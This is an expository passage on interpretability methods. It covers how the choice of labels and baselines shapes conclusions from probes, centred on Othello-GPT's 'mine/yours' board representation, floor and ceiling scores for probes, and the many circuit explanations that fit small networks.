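High accuracy at one boundary doesn't show that the boundary is natural. Suppose each sample gives a measurement of a parameter between 0 and 10, with a random error of standard deviation 0.5, and nothing special happens anywhere in the range. The best classifier is then about 96% accurate for any boundary that isn't close to an end of the range. An analyst who tried only a boundary at 4 might take the 96% as evidence of two distinct groups. Classifiers can score well on meaningless cell clusters in the same way. If the analyst moved the boundary across the whole range, accuracy would stay nearly flat, which would give no reason to prefer 4.

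Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues suggest that their method could be useful in other fields where the right labels are unknown. The requirements for applying it to rating cutoffs or cluster counts are inferred here from the physics results.

To apply this method to rating cutoffs, a developer would need the original scores and enough distinct values to see a peak. A five-point scale allows only four cutoffs. The developer would train several networks at each cutoff with the same settings and test them on new examples. Class sizes would also change with the cutoff, as with Ni and Su's thresholds for genomic peaks. If the developer sampled the same number of answers at each score, the baseline would be a known V-shaped curve.

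Even a clear peak between 3 and 4 could mean either that answers really change most there or that raters treat that step as larger than the others. The result depends on the scale, as it does with the spacing of temperatures.

Cluster counts are harder to sweep than a single boundary because going from five clusters to six can redraw every boundary. It also lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 20% to about 17% if the clusters are equal in size, so raw accuracies at different counts are not comparable. An analyst could run the same sweep on artificial data from a single population, like ClusterDE's, and look for counts at which the model is more accurate on the real data.

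The classifier would also need input that the clustering algorithm didn't use, such as separately measured protein levels if the clusters came from gene expression. Otherwise it could score well for any number of clusters, just as a network that can infer the temperature from its input scores well at any boundary.

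## Probing a game-playing model with two ways of labelling the board

Researchers can draw different conclusions about the same network depending on how they label a probe's training data. Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two groups of researchers probed it for the board position and reached opposite conclusions about how the model stores it, because they labelled the squares differently.

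### The game and the first labels

In Othello, black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of the moves doesn't directly give the current position.

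In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, and its only input is the sequence of squares played so far, with no board or rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

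Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum, was wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Its error on an untrained network was about 27%. A nonlinear probe with one extra layer was wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

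### Swapping the labels every turn

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" when white is. With these labels, a linear probe on the same network predicted the board state almost perfectly.

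In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer version and found the same difference. The table gives the accuracy of their linear probes at each layer.

| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
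| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The relation between the two labels explains the gap. For a square with a disc on it, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then m = c × p is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Multiplying by p again gives c = m × p, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other.

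Now suppose the network stores m and p as two separate linear features. A linear probe for black discs can only compute a score of the form am + bp + k:

| Disc | Player to move | m | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + b + k |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − b + k |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −a + b + k |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − b + k |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2k, and so do the two for white discs, so no choice of a, b and k can put both black scores above both white ones. If the four cases are equally common, the usual training loss is lowest when a and b are zero, so the probe ignores both features and gives each colour a 50% chance.

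This also accounts for the 75%. The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so about 47% of squares are empty on average over a full game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time.

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post by Nanda, describes training one linear probe on black's turns and another on white's, using the original colour labels. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their weights were nearly the negatives of each other. This follows from the formula, because c equals m on black's turns and −m on white's. Nanda suggests that the nonlinear probe had learned to combine the two features itself. If so, its success was good evidence that the activations contain the board but poor evidence that they store it nonlinearly.

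### Editing the board inside the network

Nanda and colleagues edited the activations in 1,000 test positions to check whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes. For example, they added the probe's "mine" direction for a square at every layer to turn the opponent's disc there into the player's own. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The table gives the average number of errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones.

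| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with the linear probe | Edit with the nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The last column uses Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the black/white probe's output matches the altered board. It works almost as well, so successful edits alone are not a reason to prefer the "mine" and "yours" labels. In any single position, turning a black disc white is the same change as switching it between "mine" and "yours". The advantage of the new labels is that one fixed direction per square works on both players' turns.

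The network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, provide evidence that doesn't depend on labelled squares. Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. both found some heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. One would expect this if the network computes the board relative to the player.

High probe accuracy did not guarantee that the network used the information the probe read. When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, where the linear probe was 99.5% accurate. A linear probe could also read the board in a one-layer model, but edits didn't change the predicted moves as they should have.

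Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, the model often had the right legal moves before the layer where the whole board became readable. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Their edits still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model probably uses the board alongside other methods.

### A floor and a ceiling for probe scores

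Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little without two reference points. The floor is the best score that anyone could get from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. If T is the probe's target, O the simple inputs and I the full input, then

floor = 1 − (average variance of T given O) / (variance of T)

ceiling = 1 − (average variance of T given I) / (variance of T)

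headroom = ceiling − floor

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / headroom

The probe score here is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe's predictions explain. For categorical targets, Garg uses accuracy instead. If a probe scores below the floor, its score is no evidence that the network computes anything beyond the simple inputs.

Garg's results for scGPT, a single-cell foundation model, show why the floor matters. The target was how precisely a set of cells can measure a gene's expression, which depends on how deeply the laboratory sequenced each cell and on how much the gene really varies between cells. The floor used sequencing depth alone. The probe scored 0.81 on one set of blood cells and 0.57 on another, with floors of 0.60 and 0.13 and a ceiling of 0.97 for both. It therefore recovered similar shares of the headroom between floor and ceiling, 57% and 52%. Across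 four datasets, the share ranged from 28% to 57%, so scGPT captures the biological variation only partially.

The ceiling can also change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effect differs from study to study. When sampling error made up more of the variation in the test data, the data contained less information, and the ceiling on the probe's score for the studies' combined precision fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The score itself fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score does not show that the network's representation had broken down.

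Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. The floor rises towards the ceiling when the target stops depending on the hidden quantity that the network has to infer, and the ceiling falls towards the floor when the input stops providing information about that quantity. The second effect dominated in the test with studies.

### Othello-GPT measured against a floor

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors, each using more information than the last, but didn't simulate flips for any of them. The last two columns give the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that linear probes recovered.

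| Information behind the floor | Floor accuracy | Black/white probe | Mine/theirs probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 33% | 96% |
| Also, recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 96% |
| Also, who placed a disc on the square, and when | 0.80 to 0.81 | −30% | 92% |

The third baseline assumes that every disc keeps the colour it had when it was placed. It is more accurate than the linear black/white probe, which scored 0.74. The mine/theirs probe scored 0.99, which is too far above the baseline to achieve without accounting for flips.

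A probe could score below the floor even if the activations contained some information about flips, if they had lost information about who placed the discs. Garg checked this by giving one linear probe both the activations and the placement information. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for black/white labels and by +0.18 for mine/theirs labels.

Garg's nonlinear black/white probe reached 89% accuracy, which is 45% of the way from the third accuracy floor to perfect accuracy. This result probably understates what the activations contain, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. Li and colleagues' best accuracy, 98.3%, would be about 91% of the way.

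A floor helps prevent analysts from overestimating what a network has learned, but not from underestimating it. An analyst with only black/white labels and a linear probe would have compared 0.74 with 0.80 and found no sign that the network tracks flips. The mine/theirs probe reads flips from the same network, so the negative result came from the labels.

The floor also depends on which inputs the analyst allows. Garg notes that including rough guesses about flips would raise the floor and leave less for the probe to recover.

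### Place names, truth and user attributes

Garg also computed floors for three published studies of Meta's Llama-2 language models, using only the wording of the input, mainly counts of short runs of letters and words. The scores for places and headlines are R², and the others are accuracies.

| Probe's target | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
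| Location of US places | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.45 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Truth of a translation, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age group | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A user's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents where places are. For places around the world and in the US, their probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, which supports the claim. For New York City, the spelling of the names predicts location about as well as the probes do, probably because many names include a borough or a number.

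Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent whether a statement is true. In their datasets of number comparisons, wording alone predicts the right answer at least 97% of the time, so a probe trained and tested on those datasets provides little evidence for this. Testing on a different kind of statement is more informative. A text classifier trained on number comparisons does no better than chance at judging Spanish–English translations, while the published probes judge them correctly 97% of the time.

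In another of Garg's transfer tests, a text classifier trained on "larger than" statements was wrong about every "smaller than" statement, because the cue it had learned reverses between the two. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right only 7% of the time on the same test. Accuracy this far below chance suggests that the probe had learned a similar cue, which its accuracy within either dataset wouldn't have revealed.

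The user attributes come from conversations in which language models played users of a given age, gender, education or social class. The text was written to reveal these attributes, and a simple text classifier does about as well as the probes used by Chen, Wu and colleagues. They took their probes' accuracy as evidence that the chatbot builds a model of its user, but Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out such an internal model.

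For these language models, Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which can only lower the share recovered. A text classifier that is too weak raises the share by setting the floor too low. The shares are therefore approximate, and comparing the probe directly with the floor is safer when the two are close.

### A search for a second copy of the board

If the network stored the board in two places, a probe might find the copy that has little effect on the network's moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for a second copy in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Their linear probe, which labelled each square as mine, yours or empty, was 99.4% accurate after layer 5. They removed the directions that the probe used from the activations, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels.

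This is good evidence against a second linear copy at that layer. But the new probe used the same labels and was also linear, so it could have missed a copy in another form, just as the first black/white probes missed the linear copy.

Singh and colleagues also described individual neurons with short rules about which squares are mine, yours or empty. These rules predicted activity well (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. This suggests that the labels are useful beyond the probes that introduced them, although they didn't test equivalent rules using black and white.

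### Structure shared between squares

A standard linear probe learns 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with one vector for each square, shared by all three labels, and one vector for each label, shared by all squares. The probe turns the activations into a matrix B and scores each combination as

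score = (square vector)ᵀ × B × (label vector)

A probe with 52 numbers per square and two per label was 99% accurate and used 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size gave 85% accuracy, so the saving depends on the structure that the squares share.

Lee and colleagues gave the probe no information about which squares are next to each other, but about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares, counted in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. That figure fell to 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards. The probe's design and the statistics of the game therefore produce some but not most of the pattern.

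Edits based on this probe changed the model's moves about as reliably as edits based on the linear probe. Lee and colleagues still decline to claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and labels separately. Their probe shows that the 192 directions can be described this way, but a plain list of the directions also describes the same activations.

### Trying labels until one works

Linear probes succeeded with the labels "mine" and "yours" after failing with "black" and "white", so one could object that an analyst can keep relabelling until a probe succeeds. In the extreme case, an analyst could label each square by whether some arbitrary activation is positive. A linear probe would predict that label perfectly, even though the label would have nothing to do with Othello.

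Nanda and colleagues had much less freedom than that. Their labels follow from the board and the turn, and the same swap applies to every square. The gain of about 24 points on unseen games is also far too large to come from picking the luckiest of a few labellings. Unlike the physicists who sweep a cutoff to test a whole range of labels, these studies compare only two labellings, so they can't rule out that a third would do as well.

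The origin of the labels also counts in their favour. Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd-numbered moves and to the same pattern with the colours reversed on even-numbered ones. He got the idea for the labels from this neuron, then tested them with a probe. He also reports that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that a linear representation underlay what the nonlinear probe found. Wattenberg, who co-wrote the 2022 and 2023 papers, had expected the opposite.

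Interventions are a further safeguard, because raising or lowering an arbitrary activation would be unlikely to make the model predict exactly the moves that are legal on an altered board.

Baselines help only if the analyst can't adjust them after seeing the probe scores, since a weak baseline is as easy to pick as a convenient label. Garg recommends stating the target, the simple inputs and the full input beforehand, and reporting several baselines where no single one is clearly right, as in the Othello table.

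A third protection is to test the labels on data that was not used to choose them. Nanda's probe for black's turns worked fairly well on white's turns once its two colours were swapped. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for mine, yours and empty also work on models trained on variants of Othello with different rules.

Tests on new data can also reveal problems that probes miss. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version sometimes predicted different moves for the same board, depending on the opening that led to it. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games contained illegal moves. Cao and colleagues conclude that a model can probably memorise patterns in its training games and still do almost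 perfectly on both legal moves and board probes. Vafa and colleagues didn't find this inconsistency in the version trained on random games. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had also done worse on the championship version, getting at least 9.4% of squares wrong.

Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves without using any labels, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. This separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of only about 0.68.

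### Several explanations that pass the same tests

These protections can rule out bad explanations and still leave more than one candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a huge number of candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The same function links the two Othello labellings, because a disc is "yours" exactly when its colour differs from the colour of the player about to move.

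Méloux and colleagues first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, even though the test required the neurons to respond correctly to interventions.

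Fewer than 2% of the small networks trained this way had exactly one such match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number. Othello-GPT has to judge 60 squares at once, so its training may rule out more explanations, but the model is far too large for anyone to count them.

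In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a network. If uniqueness does matter, they propose stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The "mine" and "yours" description of Othello-GPT is useful for prediction and control, since researchers can use it to change the model's moves in predictable ways. It doesn't yet meet the stricter criterion, because it doesn't explain how the model finds some legal moves late in the game before the whole board is readable.
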